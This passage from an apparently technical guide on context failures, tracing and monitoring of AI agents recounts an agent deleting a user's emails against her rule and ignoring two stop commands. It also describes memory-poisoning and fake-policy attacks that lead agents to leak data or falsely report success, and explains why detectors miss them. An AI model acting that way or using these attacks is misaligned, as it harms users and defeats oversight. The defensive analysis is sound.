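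The press reports rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. These are good evidence of the instruction and the deletions, but the explanation of the cause is Yue's own. To confirm it, someone would need to read the summary the agent was working from.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain everything that happened. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that after the deletions had begun, Yue told the agent to stop twice, in different words, and it carried on until Yue ended the processes by hand. Yue had already removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but was not sure of having found them all.

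Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the reply doesn't show what was in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, and it doesn't contradict the explanation that compaction removed the rule.

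Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction, and compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. They continued each of 20 compacted sessions in five ways, using phrases such as "Keep going" that didn't authorise deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 37% of continuations where the summary had lost the instruction and in 8% of those where it had survived. The continuations came from only 20 summaries, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 separate runs, but they do show that Yue's explanation is plausible.

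### Pinning rules outside the summary

The direct remedy is to keep rules out of the material that compaction replaces. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts its exact wording after every compaction. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, which would be 0.03% of the refund agent's maximum input. In the main experiment, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models.

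Pinning the rule didn't make agents refuse legitimate work. In a test of permitted actions, such as a purchase below the spending limit, agents completed 99% of the actions with the rule pinned and 90% with it in an ordinary uncompacted context. Adding 15 unrelated rules to the pinned list didn't cause any violations.

Wang and colleagues identified the rules with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read each user message and added any lasting instruction to a list. The harness then attached the list to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules. Asking the summariser to preserve the rules worked less well, and in the chat conversations the summariser kept less than 40% of them.

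The list would not have preserved the refund agent's approval rule, because the model reads only users' messages and the rule came from a policy page. The retailer could put that rule in the system instructions, since it applies to every refund. For rules that apply only to certain products, the harness could pin the relevant policy passage when the search returns it. Chen notes that pinning works only for rules that the harness can extract and quote, so it cannot preserve an unwritten understanding built up over a conversation.

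Agents can also disobey a rule that is in their context. In the inbox test, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. Among Chen's agents with a pinned rule, violations rose to 17% when a recent message was falsely presented as a policy update from the operator. Labelling the pinned rule as something only the operator could change reduced violations to 10%.

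The payment tool therefore still needs its own check for the $500 limit. Pinning is more useful for rules that are hard to express in code, such as an instruction to show the customer a draft before contacting the courier.

A pinned rule can also go stale. If the retailer raises the approval limit to $750, the harness will keep inserting the old figure after every compaction, with the same authority as before. It would be safer to pin a link to the policy page and have the harness fetch the current text each time.

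## What operators can observe in production

None of the five failures in the refund example produces an error message. The model returns an answer, the payment tool accepts its inputs, and the customer reads a polite reply. Ordinary monitoring counts crashes, timeouts and rejected requests, so it would show no problem when the agent paid $800 without approval.

The cause can also be weeks older than the symptom. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that plants praise for a cloud supplier in an AI assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. It strongly recommends that company, and the finance chief's firm commits millions to it. The recommendation reads well, and the conversation that produced it doesn't include the click.

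Bousetouane points out that behavioural tests can show that an agent ignored a policy without showing whether the cause was missing evidence, conflicting instructions or a badly described tool. To find the cause, an operator needs a record of what the model received. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the evaluation company ProofAgent.ai, also writes that teams often inspect prompts by hand and debug failures after deployment, though this is a vendor's impression rather than a survey result.

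### What a trace should contain

A trace is the stored record of one run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for tracing generative AI. They describe each operation, such as a model call or a search, as a span, which is an entry with a start, an end and named fields. The table compares what an operator needs with what the conventions cover. The information on coverage comes from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and, for memory, from a more recent summary by Wang (2026), *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry.

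| What to record | What it helps to establish | What the conventions cover |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context of every model call, in order | Whether the right policy or rule reached the model | Optional fields for instructions, messages and tool definitions |
| Source, author, version and validity dates of each item | Whether an item was planted or had expired | A document identifier and a relevance score |
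| Tokens by component | Which material is filling the window | One total for input, with cached tokens also counted separately |
| Truncation and compaction, with the text before and after | What the model lost | The reason the model stopped, but no compaction operation |
| Memory reads and writes | When a false record arrived and where it was used | Memory operations |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Where a wrong order number first appeared | An operation for running a tool |
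| Model and settings | Whether a change of model explains a change in answers | The model requested, the model that answered and the main settings |

The conventions are still in development. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21. Operators who adopt them should record which version they use, because field names may change.

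For detecting stale context, the most important information missing from traces is the version of each retrieved document. If the retailer edits its returns page without changing the identifier, the traces from August and October will list the same document, although one contains the 60-day rule and the other the 30-day rule. The harness should record a version number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does.

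Similarly, the total input token count doesn't show what fills the context. A context of 150,000 tokens may consist mostly of the customer's messages or mostly of old search results, and these need different fixes. The harness has to count the tokens in each component before joining them.

A trace can also be incomplete, because OpenTelemetry allows monitoring software to filter or shorten the messages it records. An engineer who reads a shortened trace might conclude that the approval rule never reached the model, when it was only missing from the trace. Any software that shortens a trace should mark where it did so.

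In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues compare the memory store before and after the session in which the attack arrives to identify the entries that contain the planted text. If the agent later retrieves one of those entries, they count it as persistence. If the agent writes the same content into a new entry or an existing harmless one, they count it as propagation. A retailer doesn't know in advance which session will bring an attack, but an engineer can make the same comparison afterwards if the harness logs the old and new value of every record it changes, and the identifiers of the items in the context at the time.

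### The cost of storing contexts

Each model call repeats the earlier history, so saving every context in full creates many copies. Under the refund agent's token budget, with one call in each of 28 rounds, the full contexts add up to about 2.6 million tokens. Storing each item once takes 174,000 tokens, a fifteenth as much. For each call, the trace then needs only an ordered list of item identifiers, which engineers use to rebuild the context, and a hash of the whole context to check the result.

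Privacy is harder to manage than volume. The refund agent's context includes names, addresses, purchases and anything else customers mention. OpenTelemetry makes recording message content optional and warns that it is likely to include personal data. An earlier version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any monitoring software that captured prompts to let operators turn the capture off. Traces also complicate deletion, because if a customer asks the retailer to delete an old address, removing it from the memory store leaves copies in every trace of a conversation that used it.

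Wang advises operators to decide, before they turn on content capture, which environments may record content, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who can read it. Operators could reasonably keep identifiers, hashes, token counts and events for a long time, and the text itself for a short time in a store that few people can open.

A short retention period makes planted memories harder to trace, because they can take effect long after they are planted. If the retailer deletes text after two weeks, an email that planted a false record six weeks ago will be gone when the agent uses that record. The harness can reduce this loss by keeping a note of each memory's origin for as long as the memory exists.

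### Four groups of signals

With such a trace, an operator can monitor the context's size and sources and the agent's answers and behaviour. Each of these signals reveals some failures but not others.

| Group | Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of the window in use | Overflow that is about to happen | False or expired items, and rules already lost |
| Size | Cut items and stop codes | Overflow, including answers that end early | Whether the missing text mattered |
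| Sources | Expired or replaced versions | Stale documents and memories | Pages with no recorded end date, and planted pages |
| Sources | Unusual memory writes | Some planted or mistaken memories | False facts that look like ordinary notes |
| Answers | Groundedness | Statements with no support in the context | Answers faithful to a false or expired item |
| Answers | Contradictions | Old and new versions together, miscopied details | A false item that nothing else contradicts |
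| Answers | User corrections | Errors the user can recognise | Errors that are invisible to the user or favour them |
| Behaviour | Repeated actions | Loops caused by the agent's own false beliefs | Errors that take only one step |
| Behaviour | Unusual tool order | Some attacks through memory | Memories that the harness inserts itself |

No signal in the table directly detects context rot. High window use means an agent is at greater risk, but the buried-policy failure occurs well before the window is full, and an agent may handle a context of the same length perfectly on another task.

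### Size

Operators can easily measure how much of the context window is in use, but they can misread a drop as an improvement. When the harness compacts the refund agent's longest chat, the number of tokens falls sharply, but the compaction also removes the approval rule. A sudden fall is therefore worth checking. If the harness keeps a list of pinned rules, ordinary code can search the new context for the exact wording of each one. This check has almost no false alarms, but it can't detect the loss of a rule that isn't on the list.

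An operator who monitors only cost can mistake a poor context for a good one. Bousetouane compared contexts of three quality levels using the same model, and found that the weakest could cost the least per call while producing the most dangerous behaviour. The weakest context cost little because its vague instructions and limited evidence took up few tokens.

### Sources

Checks on sources come closest to the cause of a failure because they can flag an expired page before the agent answers. Their accuracy depends on the operator's records. If the retailer has recorded that the 60-day rule ended in September, code can flag every later context that contains the old page. A recorded end date is a much stronger signal than a page's age alone. Some alerts will still be harmless, for example when the old page applies to an August purchase or the agent used the newer page.

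Unusual memory writes are harder to define. A write deserves attention if the agent made it while reading outside content, if the user had not asked the agent to remember anything, or if it contains an address, an account or a standing instruction. The screening methods covered earlier either missed many attacks or rejected many legitimate memories. In monitoring, these signs are useful mainly for deciding which records a person should read.

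*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why the text of a memory is a poor guide to its effect. An agent retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One is harmless but looks suspicious because it scores high for surprising wording, similarity to the request and the share of the model's attention it gets. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Neutralising the memory with the address prevents the leak, while neutralising the suspicious-looking one makes no difference.

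An operator could find the memory responsible for a failure by rerunning the rest of the task with each record neutralised in turn, but that takes too long while a customer is waiting. DriftGuard does the reruns beforehand and uses the results to train a separate model. In live use, that model scores each retrieved memory before the agent acts, estimating whether neutralising it would change the agent's action, stop an attack, prevent a rule violation or let the task succeed. Because the model is trained on cases its developers have already replayed, it may give a low score to a new kind of attack.

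### Answers and the groundedness check

Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied context supports an answer. A checker, usually another language model, splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the context:

G = claims that the context supports / all claims in the answer

Suppose the refund agent writes that the kettle is within its 60-day return period, that the refund is $40, and that the money will arrive within five days. The context contains the old policy page and an order record with the price, but nothing about payment times. The checker finds support for two of the three claims, so G is about 0.67. It correctly flags the five-day claim, which the agent invented, but passes the false 60-day claim because the old policy page supports it.

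This happens because the check compares the answer only with the context, so an answer faithful to a false or expired document counts as fully grounded. The table applies the check to the five failures in the refund example.

| Failure | What the agent tells the customer | Support in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order number | It has refunded order 48231 | The payment tool's result and the agent's earlier reply |
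| Planted contact | Large refunds go through a certain email address | The planted review |
| Old policy | The return period is 60 days | The expired page |
| Buried policy | Terms from a neighbouring record apply | None for this product and country |
| Lost approval rule | It has refunded $800 | The payment tool's result |

Only the buried policy should fail the check, and even that may pass, because the checker has to read the same hundreds of similar records as the agent and may confuse them too. In the case of the lost approval rule, the agent left out a step, and a check of the claims in its reply doesn't look for missing steps.

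A groundedness check can penalise correct answers. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 outdated medical advice, it kept 9 out of 83 correct answers. If the other 74 answers all followed the outdated document, a perfect groundedness checker would pass them and flag the 9 that were still right. An accuracy figure for such a checker therefore measures how well it judges support, but doesn't measure whether the supporting text is true.

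The check can still detect when the model guesses because the search missed the right page or truncation removed it. To catch the expired policy, the operator would have to compare the answer with the current policy collection instead of the context the model saw. That requires a second search and works only if the collection is correct. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a standard record for the scores of such checks but, as Wang notes, they don't perform the evaluation. The record should state which version of the sources the checker used.

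Operators can detect some of these failures by looking for contradictions. Code can detect that the order number in the payment request, 48231, differs from the one in the customer's message, 48213. A model can also flag a context that contains both the 60-day page and the 30-day page. But if the search returns only the old page, the context has no conflicting page to compare it with. Comparing answers to different customers can miss the same problem, because an agent that always uses the old page gives consistent answers.

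User corrections are valuable because customers know things the harness has no record of, such as which kettle they bought. But they give a biased picture. The customer with the wrong order number will complain when no money arrives, but the customer who got a refund on day 45 has no reason to complain and probably doesn't know that the rule changed. A customer who sends bank details to the planted address may not discover the fraud for weeks, and may then report it to the bank rather than the retailer.

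### Repeated actions and tool order

Repetition is a useful sign that an agent has written an error into its own context. A counter of identical tool calls or near-identical messages would have raised an alarm early in the 81 turns that the agent calling itself "Alex Turner" spent waiting for a reply. But it would also raise a false alarm for an agent that correctly checks a courier's tracking page every hour. The counter can also miss errors like the Pokémon agent's, because an agent can search for a nonexistent item in many places without repeating an action exactly. Tracking how long each goal has stayed on the agent's list without progress would work better in that case.

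The order of an agent's tool calls might also reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examines attacks that plant a rule in an agent's memory. In a later session, the rule leads the agent to send information to the attacker. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can read its memory only by calling a tool, it has to call that tool before it can send the information. In all 289 successful attacks of this type that Leong examined, the agent looked up its memory first.

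A detector built on this pattern separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly. But the failed attacks also took place in poisoned sessions, so this test didn't show how the detector would perform on ordinary work. Leong then ran the detector on 4,160 harmless sessions, across 13 models, in which agents used stored facts to write to colleagues. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which looking up facts was optional and 57.6% of those in which the instructions required it.

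An agent that looks up a project deadline and then emails the team takes the same steps as one that looks up an attacker's address and then emails the attacker. The detector therefore flagged every harmless session in which a lookup came before an email, and no other harmless sessions. Leong's revised paper withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the signature as a first filter, and concludes that the lookup is necessary for the attack but is not evidence of bad intent.

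The false-alarm rate also depends on details that engineers often change. When GPT-4.1 had to fetch memories by their exact names, it didn't look anything up before sending harmless emails, so it caused no false alarms. When it could search its memories by meaning, it searched first in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. Changes can also cause missed attacks. After the memory tool was renamed, the trained detector caught none of 38 attacks on GPT-4.1, but the detector caught 33 once Leong matched the new name to the old one by hand. Operators have to retest this kind of detector after every change to the agent's tools.

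The signature also appears only when the agent searches its memory through a tool call. Many harnesses instead search the memory store themselves and insert the results before they call the model, so the tool-call log doesn't show where the attacker's address came from. Attacks on this setup still succeeded in 33 of 40 trials on GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 on GPT-4o. Of the two personal agents in Dash and colleagues' benchmark, only OpenClaw, which has to search its memory, could leave this signature.

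Operators can see where the address came from if they log the harness's own searches, which OpenTelemetry already has a span type for. This doesn't reduce the false alarms, because harmless sessions contain the same searches.

Some alerts are useful even when no harm follows. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up the planted rule in all 20 of their trials but never sent anything to the attacker, so both would have triggered the detector every time. An operator who investigated would find a poisoned memory, and the attack might succeed after an upgrade to another model.

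### Attacks that develop over many steps

Another study suggests that operators need to look at more than one step at a time. In an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff, a University of Regina researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attacks against agents with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift.

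Evaluations that covered only individual steps could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some agents' behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack succeeded, so an operator who closed an investigation when the signs faded would have stopped too early.

The article recommends evaluating whole sequences of interactions, and the results support the principle. It reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many more attacks a sequence-level monitor would catch or how many harmless sessions it would flag. Leong's results are a reason for caution, because that detector also examined a sequence of actions but couldn't separate attacks from normal work.

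### Why most alerts are false

The false-alarm problem that PromptArmor had with rare attacks affects any detector of rare failures. Let π be the share of requests that go wrong, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million requests, of which 1,000 go wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 900 bad requests and 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the 20,880 alerts are real. At two minutes per alert, staff would need almost 700 hours to review them all.

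Leong's detector would do far worse. It caught 98% of attacks, but if one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alert in 250 would be real, even at the detector's lower false-alarm rate of 24.7%.

Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Catching all 1,000 bad requests, with false alarms still at 2%, would raise that share only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. This favours exact checks, such as the provenance rule for order numbers, over judgments by a model.

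Checking only high-stakes requests also raises the share of alerts that are real. Suppose 5,000 of the million requests involve refunds above $500, and 200 of these go wrong. Running the same detector on only these 5,000 requests produces 180 real alerts and 96 false ones, so about 65% are real. But this misses the other 800 bad requests, most of which presumably cost less.

### When a second signal helps

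Operators can also combine two detectors, but the benefit depends on whether both are wrong about the same requests. The table assumes that each detector catches 90% of bad requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, again with 1,000 bad requests in a million.

| Rule for raising an alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
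| Both flag it, with unrelated errors | 810 | 400 | 67% |
| Both flag it, and the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| Both flag it, with identical errors | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Either flags it, with unrelated errors | 990 | 39,560 | 2.4% |

Requiring both detectors to agree before alerting works very well if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't help if they make the same errors. Alerting when either one flags a request catches more failures but produces about twice as many false alerts.

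Adding a second groundedness checker does little to catch an answer based on the old policy. Both checkers compare the answer with the same expired page, so both pass it, even if they use models from different companies. Pairing a groundedness check with a check of validity dates works better. The date check flags the expired page, and the groundedness check can then confirm that the answer relied on it, so a high groundedness score makes the alert more serious.

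An alert that requires both a memory lookup and an outside recipient raised many false alarms in Leong's tests. The recipient check was included because attackers send information to outside addresses. The rule separated attacks from harmless sessions perfectly in the first set of tests, but only because every harmless email in that set went to a colleague. When Leong gave agents legitimate reasons to write to clients, suppliers and auditors, the rule flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails, or 45%. All 129 went to outside addresses, so the recipient check removed none of the lookup check's false alarms. The rule would be useless for the refund agent, which writes to customers all day.

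*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Karamchandani and colleagues in which forged reasoning records defeated both keyword filters and defences based on consensus.

An operator therefore has to measure how often two signals fail together on the application's own traffic. Staff can easily count false alarms by reviewing a sample of the alerts, but missed failures are much harder to find. In the example with one detector, 100 bad requests are among about 979,000 that raised no alert, so a reviewer choosing at random would read nearly 9,800 on average to find one. Testing the system on cases with known faults gives a quicker estimate, but it covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.

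## Tracing a bad answer to its cause and repairing the system

In November, an employee of the retailer notices that the refund agent has repaid a customer on day 45. The customer bought the kettle in October, after the return period had fallen to 30 days. An engineer opens the trace and finds the old 60-day page in the context of the call that requested the payment. The old page may have caused the refund, but the current page is there too, and the agent has refused other late refunds with both pages in its context.

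Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Counting cases can mislead in the same way. In one published set of attacks on agents, service responses carried the harmful text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the labelled test tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for an experiment that restores the agent's state just before the decision, changes only the suspected part of its history, and lets the agent continue.

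### Four questions, in order

Before running experiments, the engineer can narrow the search with four questions about the evidence the agent needed.

| Question | How to answer it | What a "no" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Did the collection contain the right evidence? | Check the collection as it stood that day | A missing document |
| Did the evidence reach the context? | Search the saved context, and the history before any cut or compaction | Overflow if a cut or summary removed it, otherwise a retrieval miss |
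| Were the items the agent relied on valid? | Check sources and dates, then replay without the doubtful items | Poisoning if an item was never true, stale context if it once was |
| Did the agent use the right evidence? | Replay with that evidence alone, then with the full context | Context rot if the agent succeeds only in the short context |

The lost approval rule fails the second question, the wrong order number and the planted contact fail the third, and the buried policy fails the fourth. If the agent goes wrong even in a short context with only valid evidence, the engineer should look at the instructions, the model or the service that runs it. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes software that adjusts a harness's context management, sorts information failures into four similar groups: missing, degraded, buried and polluted. The software keeps a diagnosis only if the evidence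 distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

The day-45 refund passes the first two questions because the 30-day page was in the collection and in the context. The retailer's records show that the 60-day page doesn't cover an October purchase, so the answer to the third question depends on whether the agent relied on that page.

### Replaying the refund

The engineer tests this in four steps:

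1. Rebuild the exact context of the call that requested the payment, and use the same model and settings.
2. Replace the payment tool with a dummy that records requests but pays nothing.
3. Generate the agent's next step 20 times with the context unchanged.
4. Remove one item, generate 20 more, put the item back and move on to the next.

The counts below are invented.

| Item removed | Wrong refund | Correct refusal | Other response |
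|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 60-day page | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 30-day page | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Page on gift cards | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Page on delivery times | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Note that the customer prefers email | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Order record | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Removing the 60-day page nearly eliminates the error. Seventeen errors in 20 replays are consistent with a true error rate of about 62% to 97%, and one error in 20 with a rate of up to about 25%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between 16, 17 and 18 errors are too small to interpret.

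Removing the order record also stops the wrong refunds, but only because the agent then asks for the order details. The engineer therefore has to count correct answers as well as errors. Replay measures only how much an item influences the answer, so the engineer must use the retailer's records to confirm that the 60-day page has expired.

Two more tests strengthen the diagnosis. Removing a page also shortens the context, so the engineer can instead replace the page with harmless text of the same length. The engineer can also insert the 60-day page into a context that produced a correct refusal and see whether the error appears. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list both kinds of edit among the ways to manipulate an agent's history.

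In a longer run, an item can also affect what the agent looks up next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests this by deleting one document from the results of one search, keeping everything before it, and replaying the agent from there. It repeats the test for each of the ten documents at every search.

### When removing one item misleads

If a staff guide in the context repeats the 60-day rule, removing either copy leaves the other in place, so both look harmless. When two items cause an error only together, removing either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. For example, a stored note might wrongly describe the customer as a trade customer, while a genuine page gives trade customers 60 days. Only the note is false, but removing the page also prevents the wrong refund. The table gives invented counts of wrong refunds in 20 replays.

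| What the context contains | Two copies of the old rule | False note and genuine trade page |
|---|---|---|
| Both items | 18 | 18 |
| Only the first | 18 | 1 |
| Only the second | 17 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could join the context. If v(S) is the error rate when the context contains the set of items S, the first of two items gets

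φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

If errors either always or never happen, the two copies each get half the responsibility, and so do the note and the trade page. This division is fair, but it doesn't show whether deleting one item would be enough to prevent the error, so the engineer still needs the separate counts. The method also requires many model calls. Ten items can form 1,024 different contexts, and replaying each one 20 times takes more than 20,000 calls. Sampling only some of the orders reduces that number.

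*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to the steps of a run. In an artificial case where a failure needed two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a true total of 0.91. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases.

It is also hard to tell which step caused a bad answer, because rerunning an early step reruns all the later ones. An irrelevant early step can seem important because the agent happens to decide differently later. Shah blames the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. If a hidden command led an agent to decide on a refund, this rule places the fault in that decision rather than in the payment that carried it out.

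Random variation can mislead an engineer who replays a run only once. If the agent makes an error in 30% of replays, removing an irrelevant item will seem to fix the error 70% of the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The researchers restored 62 failed runs to a random step and repeated the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations without any correction. They subtract such spontaneous recovery from the score of every proposed repair.

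Smaller effects take more replays to detect. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 50% and 30% requires about 90 replays per condition. Testing 50 harmless items at the usual 5% significance threshold will produce two or three false suspects on average, so the engineer should retest any suspect with fresh replays.

A replay can also differ from the original run unintentionally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a 5% tool-failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate. The snapshot had omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring that position removed every difference. The differences did not affect the final outcomes, and the test involved no language model. For the refund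 agent, the clock is a likelier problem. If the replay uses today's date, the customer may appear to be on day 80, when even the 60-day page would justify a refusal.

### Faster ways to attribute an answer

Instead of generating new answers, an engineer with access to the model's probabilities can keep the original answer Y and measure how much less likely it becomes without item cᵢ. For a request X and context C, the score is

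sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) attributes an answer to the model's training if no removal from the context makes the answer less likely. But duplicated text can produce nearly the same result. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, found that removing one sentence at a time gave duplicated sentences scores close to zero. Removing all the documents at once distinguishes the two cases, because the model will usually still give an answer it learned in training, but it won't give one that depended on the duplicated text.

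In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on false texts planted in three large document collections. For each question, they planted five false texts and retrieved 50 texts, from which each method selected five as most responsible for the answer. TracLLM, an earlier method from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), uses a guided search to speed up methods such as Shapley values.

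| Method | Share of named texts that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Test each text alone | 74–87% | 2 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 71–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 |

Removing one text at a time did worst of these methods, as expected when five texts all support the same false answer. Testing each text alone was fast and much more accurate, but it can do much worse when texts cause the false answer only in combination. An engineer can cover both situations with little computation by running both tests.

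AttnTrace uses the model's attention weights. It averages the highest weights in each text over 30 random subsets of the context, because several texts with the same message would otherwise divide the attention between them. Commercial models' attention weights aren't available, so AttnTrace used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to analyse their answers. With three planted texts, removing the five texts that AttnTrace identified, at least two of which must have been harmless, cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 42% to 4%, the same rate as with no attack. The planted texts were written to produce one particular answer, so an expired page might be harder to find.

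Computing exact removal scores for n parts of a context requires n evaluations of the model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε is enough to estimate all the scores with an error of about ε, however long the context is. Halving the error therefore roughly doubles the number of evaluations. The proof assumes that interactions between parts of the context weaken quickly enough as more parts are involved. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the team tested it on a one-billion-parameter model. Since the method estimates the same removal scores, it should have the same trouble with duplicates.

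Another model can read the trace and propose a cause. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the complete record of each failed run and asked for one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. A model's diagnosis is therefore a good source of possible causes, which the engineer can test by replaying the run.

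### Two faults at Anthropic

Two reports from Anthropic show how hard it is to trace a bad answer to its cause and repair the system in a large service. In both cases, the customer's text was sound, but the service mishandled it.

In August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Two other bugs overlapped with this one.

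The second fault began on 26 March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to save money by clearing Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The effect on the agent was similar to context overflow, although the material still fitted in the window.

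| Fault | What missed it | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups | A growing number of persistent user reports |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests and internal use | User feedback and examples that others could reproduce |

Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 fault partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Two unrelated experiments hid the 2026 bug from staff, and finding the cause took more than a week.

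The lost reasoning did leave traces in the data. It changed the start of each request, so the service could no longer reuse stored work from the previous one. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Agents may also have behaved differently. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found a shift from researching code first to editing it first. For most of the bug's duration, Claude Code also used a lower default reasoning effort, so the shift can't be attributed to the lost reasoning alone.

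Ordinary code could have caught the bug without judging the quality of the answer, by checking that each context in a session contains everything from the previous one, except where the harness has logged a deliberate cut.

Anthropic also used item removal on Claude Code's system prompt. Staff removed lines to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. In one evaluation, a line that limited the length of replies caused a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew that line.

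### Scheduled probes

After the 2025 fault, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A retailer can do this on a small scale with probes, which are test requests with known answers that the harness sends on a schedule.

Some probes should have answers that depend on the date. One might ask how long a customer has to return a kettle bought on 20 August (60 days), and another might ask about one bought on 20 October (30 days). An agent that answers 60 to both may be using the expired page, and one that answers 30 to both has lost a page it still needs. Whoever changes the policy must also update the expected answers, or the probes will go stale.

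Another kind of probe checks whether rules survive compaction. A scripted conversation has the agent find the $500 approval rule by search, continues with routine work until the harness compacts the history, and then requests an $800 refund. Code checks whether the compacted context still contains the rule and whether the agent asks for a manager's approval. The two results can differ, because an agent may break a rule that is still in its context or ask for approval even after losing the rule.

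A rare fault needs many probes. If a fault affects a share r of requests at random, the chance that at least one of n probes encounters it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each probe had a 0.8% chance of hitting the fault, the retailer would need about 370 probes for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. At 16%, it would need 18. A probe that hit the fault might still get the right answer.

Probes also have to go through the system the same way real customers' requests do. A probe that always starts a new conversation could not have triggered the 2026 bug, which appeared only after a conversation had been idle for an hour. But probes mustn't pay real refunds or write to memory shared between customers.

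### Repairing the system

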